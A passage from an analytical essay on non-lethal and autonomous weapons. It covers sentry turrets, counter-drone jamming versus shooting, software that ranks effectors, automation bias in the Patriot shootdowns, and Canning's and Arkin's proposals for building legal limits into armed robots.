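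Heyns also thought that police with better equipment have greater duties. If they have a less dangerous option, they should use it where appropriate, and if they have more advanced technology, they must take more care in deciding whether to use force and how much. The Pentagon's directive on non-lethal weapons imposes neither duty.

Heyns separately questioned whether remotely operated weapons should be as readily lawful for police as for soldiers in combat, because police have a much stronger duty to consider each person's circumstances, including their intent. An unmanned weapon also generally can't arrest anyone, so it removes an alternative to force that an officer on the spot would have. In UN News' *Growing use of drones in law enforcement may violate human rights*, he adds that such machines can't help people who need it. A soldier in a tower at Aroub might see on the screen that a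 sponge-tipped bullet had hit a boy in the eye, but nobody would be at the turret to treat him.

Heyns doubted that autonomous weapons could judge how much force a situation allows, since they are poor at interpreting human intentions. One of his examples is a non-lethal system, developed by a German company, that releases doses of tear gas without an operator when someone ignores a warning and walks further into a restricted area. A shepherd who misunderstood the loudspeaker warning would probably survive, but the system could still gas him.

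Heyns urged governments to consider whether such weapons, lethal or not, could ever be lawful in policing. Amnesty International (2021) argues that they could not, because robotic weapons without "meaningful and effective human control" can't make decisions about force that comply with human rights law, whether their makers call them lethal or non-lethal.

Heyns objected partly on grounds of dignity, and that objection would hold even if the machine made no mistakes. His example was police using unmanned weapons against striking mineworkers, who could easily feel that the state was treating them as less than human. Omar Shakir of Human Rights Watch made a similar complaint about the West Bank turrets when he spoke of "digital dehumanization". Heyns would probably have objected even if the turrets hurt fewer people than soldiers did, since he counted dignity among the rights at stake, along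 with life and bodily integrity. Someone who cares mainly about injuries might accept the insult in that case.

The UN human rights office's 2020 guidance on less-lethal weapons in policing states that police should generally fire rubber or sponge projectiles only at the legs or lower abdomen of a violent person, and only to prevent imminent injury. The office also warns that firing them from a height makes head strikes more likely, and the Aroub turrets stand on a tower. Precise aiming may offset some of that risk, but a person who bends to pick up a stone can still move his head into the path of a round aimed at his legs.

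Heyns had suggested that a panel of experts with no ties to the manufacturers or the police should test such weapons. The panel would test the weapon, ammunition, sights and rules of use together, in realistic conditions such as darkness. Such a test could have checked the accuracy claims before the army put a turret over a busy street.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members use tear gas for riot control but not as a method of warfare. South Korea is a member, so it may shoot an invading soldier in the DMZ but may not use tear gas against him. A less lethal sentry gun on such a border would have to use something else, such as rubber bullets or sound.

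### Limits by ammunition and limits by design

The army's promise that the West Bank turrets would not use live fire concerned ammunition and policy, and the published descriptions of the turrets include no design feature that would prevent live fire. Smart Shooter's main business is aiming equipment for ordinary firearms, and it advertises that the equipment increases their "accuracy, lethality, and situational awareness". It is not publicly known whether the barrels at Hebron and Aroub could take live rounds as they are or would first need a part changed.

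The range of ammunition seems to have changed within two months. In September, after the Haaretz report, the army specified that the Hebron turret would fire only sponge-tipped bullets during the pilot. By November it was saying that the system also fired tear gas, and the residents of Aroub were already keeping their windows shut. Both kinds of ammunition were approved for crowd control, so the army had not broken its promise about live fire. But the people living under the turrets were now exposed to a different effect, and the army did not need to buy a new weapon to cause it.

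A designer can set a firmer limit by building a turret that can't produce the stronger effect. A pepper sprayer can't fire a bullet, and neither can a launcher whose chamber is too short for a live cartridge. To make such a turret lethal, an army would have to replace the weapon, which usually requires a purchase, new tests and the agreement of several more people. The designer or buyer therefore effectively chooses the effect. If a turret is non-lethal only because of its ammunition, the commander effectively makes that choice and may be able to have a soldier change the ammunition within hours.

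An army has reasons to prefer a turret that can fire both lethal and non-lethal ammunition. The same base may face a protest one week and an armed raid the next, and a turret that fires only pepper spray would be little use in the raid. Changing the ammunition can also make a weapon less harmful, as with the rubber bullets Samsung offered for its machine gun. However, a commander is most likely to want live ammunition during an attack or a riot, when fear is high and there is little time to consider who else is in the street. Someone could also load the wrong kind by mistake.

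Scharre told McNeil that without international rules it was only a matter of time before automated systems like these carried deadly weapons. Israeli forces had already used lethal remote-controlled guns along the Gaza border. These were Sentry Tech, the Israeli model in SIPRI's survey, and an operator decided whether to fire. Haaretz also mentioned a live-fire system in Gaza in its report on Hebron. There appear to be no public reports of the turrets at Hebron or Aroub firing live rounds.

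The people of Aroub have to take the army's word for this, because they can't see from the street what is in the barrel. An outside inspector with a photograph of the turret couldn't tell either. If the turret had a spray nozzle instead of a barrel, both the residents and the inspector could see that it couldn't shoot.

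## Counter-drone defences and the choice between jamming and shooting

A drone has nobody on board, so a system that brings one down harms people mainly by accident. Wreckage may fall on someone, a bullet that misses may land in a village, or jamming may disrupt an overhead aircraft's satellite navigation. If a drone crosses the fence while the lost shepherd is standing there, he is a bystander, and the danger to him depends on what the base uses against the drone.

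Devin Kowalski, an FBI official, told reporters that the American counter-drone plan assumes the worst possible payload, such as explosives or a chemical agent, or something harmless that sets off a stampede at a large event (Vincent (2026), in *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*). An operator often can't tell a drone carrying such a payload from one that a hobbyist has flown too far.

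### What each effector does to bystanders

| Effector | How it stops a drone | Main dangers to others |
|---|---|---|
| Jammer | Drowns out the drone's control link or satellite navigation | Aircraft nearby lose navigation or radio; the drone may crash |
| False navigation signals ("spoofing") | Make the drone miscalculate its position | Aircraft may follow the same false position without noticing |
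| Net | Tangles the propellers | Drone and net fall together |
| Microwaves | Disrupt or burn out the electronics | Damage to other electronics in the beam; falling drone |
| Laser | Heats the drone until a part fails | The beam can carry on past the drone and injure a pilot's eyes; falling wreckage |
| Gun | Hits the drone with bullets or fragments | Stray rounds; falling wreckage |
| Missile | Destroys the drone by blast or collision | Heavier debris; loss of life if the target is really a crewed aircraft |

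Shooting down a drone mostly endangers people under it or in the line of fire. Jamming and spoofing do less damage at any one spot but affect a much larger area. Lisa Dyer, who heads the GPS Innovation Alliance, an American industry association, warned that they affect "all of the systems that are operating in areas around it" (Vincent, 2026, *Director of GPS Innovation Alliance warns of risks to civilians*). Jamming is also less certain to work. A drone that loses its signal may land, hover or fly home, but one that steers by its own camera may carry on.

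Designers can reduce some of these dangers. C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, fires bullets that self-destruct if they miss. Its computer receives the flight paths of civil and friendly aircraft and works out where the gun may fire. A speaker at a meeting described in the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) said that nobody had reported any collateral damage from such defences in 11 years.

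### Jamming and the crash of an air ambulance

The best-documented recent case of military jamming disrupting a civil flight occurred during a test, not an attempt to stop a drone. Shortly after midnight on 14 May 2026, a medical plane flying to Ruidoso, New Mexico, hit a mountain ridge. The crash killed both pilots and both nurses on board and started a wildfire that burned for weeks. Federal investigators found that the plane's GPS had malfunctioned because the military was jamming the signal across the area (Funk, 2026, *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed*).

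The pilots' association AOPA gives a timeline in *GPS jamming active when King Air struck mountain*. The crew told air traffic control they had lost GPS. At 12:01 the controller asked a supervisor to get the jamming stopped, and the supervisor called the military at 12:05. By 12:07 the plane was transmitting its position normally again. At 12:08 the crew reported seeing Ruidoso, and the controller cleared them to land by sight. At 12:10 air traffic control told the military it could resume jamming. The plane hit the ridge at 12:15.

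The investigators do not expect to name a cause before 2027. John Cox, a retired airline pilot, told Funk that losing GPS should not lead to the loss of an aircraft, and that a crew who could see the runway should also have seen the mountain. But the night was moonless, and a fault in the airport's weather broadcast ruled out both instrument approaches. The authorities had issued a warning about the jamming, but the crew may not have known of it. *GPS Interference Testing* (2026), a US government safety notice from the Interagency Aviation Accident Prevention Bulletin, states only that jamming "may have contributed" to the crew's loss of navigation.

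Jamming is reversible in that someone can switch it off, but here the plane's signals took six minutes to return to normal after the controller's request. Three other aircraft lost GPS at about the same time. The range had scheduled this test and published a warning covering a radius of 240 nautical miles, but a base that jams an unexpected drone can't warn pilots the day before.

Jamming may also be less dangerous to civil aircraft than spoofing, because a pilot who knows that GPS has failed can turn to other instruments but may not notice a false position. Some tests in the region use spoofing, and according to the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026), the Army placed powerful jammers around the edge of the range to drown out the false signals before they could mislead civil aircraft.

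### How software recommends an effector

A base may have several effectors and very little time to compare them, so software can do the comparing. Broadly, the program combines radar and camera reports into a track and estimates what the object is and where it is going. It lists the effectors that can reach the object and that current orders allow, then scores each one by combining its estimated chance of stopping the drone with the estimated harm to others. Depending on the mode, it either shows the ranking to an operator or automatically uses the top-ranked effector.

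An invented formula shows how much depends on one number:

score = 100 × chance of stopping the drone − w × expected harm to others

Suppose each option's score is its percentage chance of stopping the drone minus w times the harm it risks, where w sets how much harm counts. One unit of harm is a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a bystander. The jammer has a 70% chance of stopping the drone and carries 1 unit of harm, so it scores 70 − w. The gun has a 90% chance and carries 10 units, so it scores 90 − 10w.

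| w | Jammer | Gun | Software recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 | 80 | Gun |
| 2 | 68 | 70 | Gun |
| 3 | 67 | 60 | Jammer |
| 5 | 65 | 40 | Jammer |

The scores are equal when 20 = 9w, so the gun has the better score whenever w is below about 2.2. The drone, the weapons and the people nearby are the same in every row of the table. Whoever sets w therefore chooses between the jammer and the gun for every drone with these figures, often long before the attack.

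The weight also sets how many drones count as much as a bystander's life. A bystander's death is 10,000 units of harm and so subtracts 10,000 × w points, while stopping a drone adds 100. With w at 1, the software treats one death as equal to letting 100 drones through. At the break-even point, the number is about 222. An officer might enter a 2 in a settings menu without much thought, but hesitate to say aloud that one death is equal to letting 200 drones through.

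The result also depends on the harm estimates. Over empty desert, the gun might cause no more harm than the jammer and would win at any weight. Near an airport, the jammer's expected harm might rise to 5 units, and the gun would then win at any weight below 4. The formula also treats every drone as equally worth stopping. If only one drone in ten is dangerous and the software gives credit only for stopping those, the jammer's score becomes 7 − w and the gun's becomes 9 − 10w. With w at 1, the jammer now wins by 6 to −1, and the gun scores worse than letting the drone pass, which scores 0.

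A program can give a weight to the danger from bullets without using an explicit formula. A rule such as "jam first, and shoot if the drone comes within 300 metres" gives up some chance of stopping the drone early in order to reduce that danger. Whoever wrote the rule has decided how much danger is worth avoiding, but the program does not show that decision as a number.

Public accounts of the current American counter-drone guidance do not show who sets such weights, or whether the software in use has an explicit one. But a directive from Hegseth, the defence secretary, makes the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, JIATF-401, a repository for "common hazard assessments" and approved ways of reducing the hazards (Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). If designers take their harm estimates from there, the task force will influence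 what the software recommends at every base, whoever sets w.

### Seconds to decide

A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers a kilometre in 36 seconds. If a base detects it two kilometres away and has to stop it at least 500 metres out, the base has 54 seconds. If identifying the drone takes 20 seconds and aiming takes 5, the commander has 29 seconds to choose an effector, assuming someone finds the commander at once. Incoming rockets and missiles leave less time. A person is included in the sequence to prevent mistaken shootdowns but, as Brookings points out, also makes a successful interception less likely.

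Commanders therefore make most of the choice beforehand, through the system's mode and their standing orders. With C-RAM, the commander decides when to switch the system on and can switch it off, but the computer selects and attacks the individual rockets. When someone at the Red Cross meeting asked whether a person would realistically have time to intervene, a speaker replied that C-RAM operated only for limited periods. That limits how long civilians are exposed to a mistake, but it doesn't give the operator more time to notice one.

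The best-known case of such advance choices going wrong involves the Army's Patriot missile defence system. Patriot has an automatic mode and a semi-automatic one, in which it fires only if an operator authorises it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, mistaking them for enemy missiles. The three men who died were Kevin Main, David Williams and Nathan White, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing “Fratricide”* (2005). In a third incident, an American jet fired on a Patriot radar.

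John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, explains the second shootdown in *Patriot Wars* (2017). After the loss of the Tornado, commanders left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, because they wanted a second look before anything fired. Then interference between radars produced a false missile track. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the crews should prepare. But the units below him were in automatic mode, which he had either forgotten or never known, so the first available launcher fired and its missile destroyed the F/A-18.

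The engineers had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft. The Army first instructed crews not to use the automatic mode, but came to rely on it after using it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. Hawley argued against this reliance in 1992, without success.

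A Patriot launcher carries only missiles, so misidentifying an aircraft was likely to kill its crew. A jammer would probably have left all three men alive, but it would not have stopped a Scud. The Army could more realistically have changed the operating mode, or made the system require more evidence before it fired.

The scoring formula would also need to count this kind of error. Suppose the "drone" has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an aircraft with two people in it, and a hit would kill both. With a 90% chance of hitting, the gun's expected harm rises from 10 units to 28, so a formula that counted only people on the ground would miss nearly two thirds of the harm. At 28 units, the gun beats the jammer only when w is below about 0.7.

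### Over-reliance on the machine's advice

Automation bias is researchers' term for unwarranted reliance on a machine's output. According to Armed Forces Journal, people stop monitoring properly, trust the machine uncritically and in effect hand control to it. An Army general described the practical difficulty to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

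Hawley found that the Army had trusted Patriot naively and had not prepared its crews to supervise it. He calls an automated system with a badly trained crew "a de facto fully automated system" (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2017). A system may therefore have a human in the loop on paper while the operator approves whatever appears on the screen. If a counter-drone display shows "gun 80, jammer 69" with 29 seconds left, most operators will probably press the button for the gun, and so carry out the decision of whoever set w.

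Reprimanding the operator would do little about this. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer in the F/A-18 case for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought it undeserved because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. According to Armed Forces Journal, his laboratory's team traced the errors to decisions that developers, software engineers, testers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

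*Machine Failing* (2024) traces design problems in military systems to the way the Pentagon buys software. Contractors typically fix the design first and hear from soldiers late, when changes are expensive. Hawley recalled an early Patriot interface so sensitive that "an insect could land on it even and change the settings", and the Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money. For counter-drone software, it would help to have operators try the rankings before the design is final, and to show them the expected harm separately from the total score.

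This evidence comes largely from a close study of a few accidents, partly by someone who had predicted them, and it doesn't measure how often operators accept bad advice. Patriot crews in 2003 also had no choice of effector. Nobody appears to have published a test of how often operators use a jammer instead of the recommended gun when the software's estimate of harm is wrong.

### The anti-drone laser in Texas

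In February 2026 an American anti-drone laser led to two airspace closures in Texas. The Pentagon had allowed Customs and Border Protection, the civilian border agency, to use the laser near Fort Bliss, an Army base beside El Paso (Kim, Finley and colleagues, 2026, *Pentagon let CBP use anti-drone laser before FAA closed El Paso airspace*). Nobody coordinated this with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which oversees civil flight safety. Late on 10 February the FAA announced a ten-day closure of the city's airspace. It lifted the closure within hours, but by then airlines had cancelled flights and travellers were stranded.

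Officials first blamed the closure of El Paso airspace on an incursion by Mexican drug cartels' drones, then backtracked and attributed it to an anti-drone laser (Crellin (2026), in *El Paso flights resume after anti-drone laser testing*). Reports conflict on what the laser hit. Sources told ABC News that it had shot down an object, which one of them described as a balloon (*FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute*, 2026). According to an Associated Press report carried by Michigan Public (2026), it hit no target.

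On 26 February the military itself fired the laser near Fort Hancock, about 50 miles southeast of El Paso. It brought down a "seemingly threatening" drone that, according to members of Congress, belonged to Customs and Border Protection (Fortune, 2026). The FAA closed more airspace. The agencies involved said in a joint statement that they were working together "in an unprecedented fashion" against cartel drones (OPB, *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say*, 2026).

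The soldiers at Fort Hancock mistook a friendly aircraft for a hostile one, as the Patriot crews had. The government lost a drone and restricted the airspace for some hours, but nobody appears to have been hurt, mostly because the drone had no crew. The choice of effector also mattered somewhat, because a jammer might have forced the drone to land or turn back intact, though it could have interfered with flights in the area.

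The FAA stopped all airline flights at El Paso because it had no agreed assessment of what the laser might do to an airliner. The Pentagon and the FAA later tested the laser together. By November the government was citing a completed safety assessment and a temporary flight restriction along the southern border (Newsroom America's *Five Federal Agencies Expand Counter-Drone Effort to Protect U.S. Airspace* (2026)).

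### Who may use which effector under current American rules

The current approval rules are in a memo that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 and reissued as a "corrected copy" dated 5 November, with corrections concerning which legal office handles what. Under the memo, officials must record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to JIATF-401 (Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

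The memo does not give anyone new authority to fire. According to the department's summary in Newsroom America's *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026), it leaves the rules on operational use unchanged, including those under the federal law on defending military sites against drones. It changes how quickly a commander can get an effector:

- For jammers, the department's chief information officer must review how units request radio frequencies and recommend ways to speed up approval.
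- For weapons in general, the armed services may not repeat a safety review of the same system in the same configuration and use, unless a material change creates a new risk. Legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days once the reviewers have the information they need.
- For tested software and networked equipment, permission to operate should take days or weeks instead of months.

If an official does not act on a request within 30 days, the requester notifies Hegseth's office. Officials may also grant interim or conditional approvals if tests indicate that the risk is low or manageable. An official who refuses a gun near a town must now explain the refusal in writing to a task force whose job is to get counter-drone equipment into use. In the scoring formula, the memo raises the penalty for letting a drone through and leaves the penalty for harming bystanders unchanged. That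 may be right if slow paperwork has left bases exposed, but it makes the quality of the safety reviews more important, particularly whether reviewers treat moving a gun from a desert range to a suburb as the same use.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons also exempts automated jammers from review by senior officials, because they use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

Hegseth had widened commanders' authority to act against drones in guidance he signed on 8 December 2025. Task & Purpose reported that a watchdog had found that some bases had little or no ability to respond to drones, and that their leaders were unsure which sites the law covered. The Department of War's *JIATF-401 Announces Updated Guidance to Counter Drone Threats in the Homeland* lists the changes. Commanders may now act beyond the fence line. They may judge a threat from the "totality of circumstances",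 and unauthorised surveillance of a protected site now counts as a threat in itself. Trained contractors may operate the equipment. Commanders had 60 days to issue procedures for their bases, and any rule on when to jam and when to shoot is most likely to be in those procedures.

The published summaries of the 2025 and 2026 guidance do not assign specific effectors to specific ranks. A base commander's choice therefore depends on which systems the department has approved and supplied, what local procedures allow, and what the military has told the FAA. The military must formally notify the FAA of any counter-drone action in American airspace.

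On 9 November 2026 five departments, including Defense and Transportation, announced an agreement on testing and using counter-drone systems. They did not publish its text. According to their press release, which Vincent quotes, the FAA will quickly assess the safety risks of proposed systems, supply data on any unsafe conditions and recommend ways to reduce the risk. The release does not mention an FAA veto. If the FAA thinks a system needs more precautions, it can take its own, "including restricting airspace", as it did at El Paso.

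## Two proposals to build the choice into the machine

Counter-drone software can already rank a jammer against a gun, but its targets usually have nobody on board. In the 2000s two Americans proposed rules for armed robots that would face people. John Canning, an engineer at the US Navy's weapons laboratory in Dahlgren, Virginia, wanted robots to attack weapons autonomously but leave killing people to humans. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, wanted software that would check each lethal action against the law of war before the robot carried it out. Both argued that a robot could use milder force than a soldier could because it has no life to lose.

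### Canning's plan to attack the bow and spare the archer

On 23 September 2003 the Dahlgren laboratory held a meeting about armed robots that could decide for themselves when to fire. The engineers expected the law to be a major problem, as Canning recalls in *You've just been disarmed. Have a nice day!* (2009), so they invited lawyers from the Navy and the Pentagon.

According to Canning and Dabringer (2010), in *Ethical Challenges of Unmanned Systems*, the Navy's lawyers were going to insist on a person in the loop for any robot designed to target people. But a robot that targeted only the "bow" or the "arrow", and not the human "archer", might be able to fire without a person's approval.

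Canning turned this distinction into a plan, *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems*, which he presented in 2006. The Register (2007) quoted his summary of it: "Let machines target other machines, and let men target men." An armed robot would find and destroy enemy weapons without human approval. It would first warn the enemy that it was about to attack his weapon, and use something non-lethal, such as the Active Denial heat beam, to make him drop it. If the army wanted to kill a particular person, an operator would take control. A setting that Canning called "Dial-a-Level" would switch between the two modes.

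Canning hoped the heat beam would spare enemy lives and also let the army do without most of the operators of its armed robots. He wrote that keeping an operator "welded" to every robot was a "performance- and cost-killer" for an army that wanted large numbers of them.

American military lawyers review every new weapon. They check whether it causes needless suffering, whether troops can direct it at lawful targets, and whether a treaty or statute forbids it. Canning thought the second test was the critical one for robots, since insurgents and civilians often dress alike. The law did not require him to limit robots to targeting weapons rather than people. His slides quote an Air Force lawyer, Major Craig Burton, who saw no legal difference in many situations between targeting a gun and targeting the person holding it. Canning deliberately gave up some lawful targets to simplify the robot's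 task, because a rifle is easier to recognise than hostile intent.

Canning also pointed to weapons that the US military had already used to attack equipment automatically, including the CAPTOR mine, Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against missiles. These precedents show that lawyers accept such attacks, but the attacks can still kill people. A CAPTOR torpedo would probably have drowned a submarine's whole crew. Canning acknowledged that people might die "as a secondary consequence", and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 had already killed three.

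For this reason Canning and Dabringer separate weapons that the enemy rides in from weapons that he carries. A robot could stop a tank by disabling its engine, or make it useless by putting a hole through the barrel of its main gun, and the crew might survive either. A rifle is harder to disable without harming the soldier who holds it. Canning liked to describe a "dream machine" that would walk up to an enemy soldier, take his rifle, saw it in half with a diamond-tipped saw and hand back the pieces.

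To take the rifle by hand, a robot would have to cross open ground under fire and overpower the man holding it. If it shot at the rifle instead, it would be aiming a few centimetres from his face and hands, and a slight miss or a fragment of the rifle could kill him. The heat beam might make him drop the rifle, or he might run off with it. A robot that aims the beam at a man's skin is also targeting a person, so Canning's plan works only if the lawyers' demand for a human in the loop covers lethal force alone.

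An enemy who knew the robot's limits could exploit them. Fighters might leave their rifles behind and tip the robot over by hand, or carry their weapons in the middle of a crowd. At the fence in the earlier example, the man with wire cutters has no weapon for the robot to attack, but a shepherd who carries an old rifle against wolves does. The best argument for the plan is that if the robot mistook the shepherd for a fighter, he would probably lose only his rifle, which is much less harm than a machine gun would do.

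Canning worried about a different trick, in which the enemy would deceive a robot into killing someone it shouldn't. He proposed recording all the sensor data, as American police cars record traffic stops, so that the army could prove what had happened. This would do more to protect the army's reputation than to protect the victim.

### How Arkin's governor chooses a weapon

Arkin was willing to let a robot kill people without an operator's approval if software could keep it within the law. The US Army Research Office funded his project for three years from 2006. Its central part was the "ethical governor", which he named after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapons that would carry it out, and it can block or change the attack. It works in five steps:

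1. It turns sensor readings and mission data into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility".
2. It checks whether the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. Someone sets the threshold before the mission.
3. It goes through a list of prohibitions, which programmers have written from the law of war and the rules of engagement. If any of them applies, the robot may not fire.
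4. It looks for an obligation, meaning an order that requires an attack on this kind of target. Without one the robot may not fire, even if nothing forbids it.
5. It searches for a weapon and a release point that will stop the target with acceptable harm to others.

If a target has surrendered or is wounded, the governor treats him as a noncombatant and tells friendly forces to take him prisoner.

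The fourth step is stricter than the law, which generally lets soldiers attack enemy fighters without requiring them to. The fifth step is where the governor chooses the effect. It compares the expected collateral damage with the importance of the target on a scale from 1 to 5. Arkin's team filled in the limits with invented values:

| Importance of the target | Most collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
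| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

An officer who rates a target 5 therefore removes the limit on collateral damage, but the prohibitions, such as the one on hitting hospitals, still apply.

Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe the search as making the target's destruction as likely as possible while keeping collateral damage as low as possible. The prototype resolved conflicts between these aims by the order of its search. It began with the most effective weapon and looked for the release point that would do the least harm. If that harm was within the limit, the search ended; otherwise, the program tried a weaker weapon. It therefore chose the most effective acceptable weapon, even if a weaker one could have destroyed the target with less harm.

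### The cemetery and the taxi

Arkin's team tested the governor in a computer simulation of an unmanned aircraft. The aircraft carried missiles and bombs, so its only non-lethal option was to hold fire. To generate attacks for the governor to evaluate, the team had the rest of the software propose one on every enemy it identified.

The first scenario was based on an incident in 2006, when the American military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The simulated aircraft found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery inside its kill zone. The governor matched the cemetery to a rule against attacks near cultural landmarks and blocked the strike.

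This was the right result under the rule, but the rule is simpler than the law, which lets a protected site lose its protection if fighters use it for military purposes. A governor that never allows fire near a landmark would give fighters a good reason to gather there. Arkin's software has the same weakness here as Canning's robot, though its mistake spares lives.

In the second scenario an enemy convoy was passing between a hospital and a crowded apartment building, with a taxi standing to the south. None of the prohibitions ruled out an attack, and the orders required one. The governor rejected release points that would have damaged either building, then found one from which a 500-pound bomb would damage neither. The bomb might still have killed the people in the taxi. The team had set the target's importance at a level that allowed limited collateral damage, so the governor permitted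 the attack.

In the team's invented weapon data, the bomb had a 90% chance of stopping the convoy and could hurt civilians up to 2,000 feet away. A Hellfire missile had only a 20% chance, but it endangered civilians only within 20 feet. The aircraft carried four Hellfires. If each had an independent 20% chance, firing all four would have stopped the convoy about 59% of the time, probably without harming the people in the taxi. Commanders might disagree about whether to accept the lower chance to save those people. The prototype never compared the two options, because its search ended with the bomb.

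In both simulations, the program followed its rules. The team supplied the facts, including which vehicles belonged to the enemy and where the hospital was, so the results don't show whether a real aircraft could have determined these facts itself.

### Two keys to fire and one to stop

*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes how operators can override the governor's decision. An operator who thinks the robot is about to make a mistake can stop it at once, alone and without giving a reason. Making it fire against the governor's decision takes two people, ideally the operator and the operator's immediate superior. The system shows them each rule they would be breaking, and they have to acknowledge every one. It then reports the override to higher authorities.

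Arkin and his colleagues generally advise against allowing the second kind of override and think it may be wise to omit it altogether. The robot could then err only by failing to fire. That error would be safe at an empty fence but could be deadly if the robot were protecting a convoy.

Before a mission, the operator must also read each order that would require the robot to kill, tick a box to accept it, and finally type their name. When the team tried this part with one of its own experimenters playing an untrained user, the screens displayed the right warnings. The team left it to later experiments to test whether soldiers would think about the warnings or click through them, as Patriot crews accepted what their displays showed.

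Whoever writes the rules has more influence over the effect than the operator who types a name. Arkin and colleagues acknowledge this and assign "great responsibility" to those who draft the rules of engagement and those who translate them into code. The operator can refuse the mission or stop an attack, but cannot make the governor try the missiles before the bomb.

### Objections to the governor

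Peter Asaro, a philosopher who studies military robots, doubts that programmers can translate the law of war into code. As Canning and Dabringer summarise his view, that law is a mixture of laws, rules of thumb and principles that call for interpretation and value judgments. Arkin and his colleagues reply that the law and the rules of engagement are fairly clear about what they require and forbid, so ordinary logic is enough. They are right about the cemetery scenario, because "Do not attack near a cemetery" is easy to encode. Asaro is right about the taxi scenario, because whether a convoy is worth the lives of the people in a taxi is a value judgment, and the governor can make it only because someone has already assigned a number to the convoy's value.

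Getting the robot reliable information is a more serious problem. Arkin and colleagues assume that a robot can tell fighters from civilians and estimate the certainty of that judgment, but they concede that this is "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations". They expect robots to do this better than people eventually, because robots can carry more kinds of sensors, process data faster and draw on reports from many places at once. Until then, a robot could move to get a better view when the identification of a target is uncertain.

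Sensors and recognition software have improved much since Arkin wrote, but better cameras only help establish facts that are visible. A man digging beside a road at night may be planting a bomb or repairing a water pipe. Modern systems also tend to recognise targets with machine learning, which can become unreliable in unfamiliar surroundings. If such a system wrongly labels the man a fighter with 99% certainty, the governor will apply sound rules to the wrong person.

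Arkin kept machine learning out of the governor's rules so that people could inspect them. An army could now give its written rules of engagement to a language model instead of translating them into logic. The model would handle vague terms such as "hostile intent" better than Arkin's code could, which partly answers Asaro's objection. But a lawyer could no longer predict what the robot would do by reading its rules.

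Canning and Dabringer had two objections to the governor. They put the chance of delivering such complicated software without bugs at close to zero, and asked how anyone would know when they had removed the last bug. They also thought a robot that targeted people by itself was unlikely to pass an American legal review.

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, raised the concern that if a robot commits a war crime, it may be unfair to punish a commander who could not have foreseen it. Arkin's acceptance screens are meant to settle this beforehand by recording who took responsibility, but that person may still be unable to foresee the failure. Arkin (2017) writes in *A roboticist's perspective on lethal autonomous weapon systems* that, to a roboticist, autonomy simply means delegating decisions to a machine. On that view, responsibility for a bad decision lies with the people who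 delegated it, though it may be hard to say which of them.

Sparrow later reviewed the debate between Arkin and his critics in *Robots and respect*. He found the argument that autonomous weapons are evil in themselves weaker than some critics had claimed, but still strong enough to support a ban. The strongest version of that argument depends on seeing the robot itself as the killer, so it would be much weaker against a machine that only sawed rifles in half.

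Arkin's general answer is that critics should compare robots with real soldiers, who sometimes kill civilians out of fear or anger. In a 2015 exchange he called the existing level of civilian casualties "utterly and wholly unacceptable". The comparison is fair, but a simulation with invented weapons can't show whether robots or soldiers would do better. *Ethical Robots*, in Communications of the ACM, reported that it was unclear when the Pentagon would use the governor, "if ever".

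### Whether a robot can afford to wait

A soldier who sees someone raise what might be a rifle has perhaps a second to decide, and may die if he waits. Arkin and his colleagues point out that soldiers often plead self-defence after killing civilians, a plea a robot can't make. They argue that a robot should therefore put civilian lives above its own survival, which few soldiers could manage. Canning and Dabringer make the same point, writing that "robots have no life to lose".

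The argument works best for a robot that is alone and guarding nothing urgent, such as a turret on a remote stretch of fence. But robots cost money, which might affect the rules. Suppose a robot costs $200,000, and waiting for clear proof of hostility gets it destroyed in one encounter out of 20. Waiting costs an average of $10,000 per encounter. If it prevents one wrongful death in 100 encounters, the army pays $1 million for each life it saves. Many people would consider that cheap, but a commander who has lost six robots in a month and can't get replacements may lower the threshold of proof anyway.

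Canning's own plan is hard to reconcile with his argument for leaving lethal force against people to a human. Under the heading "Protection", he writes in his slides that robots should expect to draw fire and should respond by attacking its source ("Kill the source"). If the source is a man with a rifle, this would mean killing a person to protect a machine. Canning may have meant only the rifle, but a robot under fire would have little time to separate the rifle from the man.

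A robot that lets itself be destroyed may also leave people unprotected, such as soldiers asleep behind a turret. Arkin's team allows robots to use force to defend soldiers, so the pressure to fire early returns in those cases. C-RAM and Patriot are almost always in this position. Even a robot that protects nobody can endanger soldiers. Canning and Dabringer mention reports of troops who had grown attached to their robots and took excessive risks to recover them under fire.

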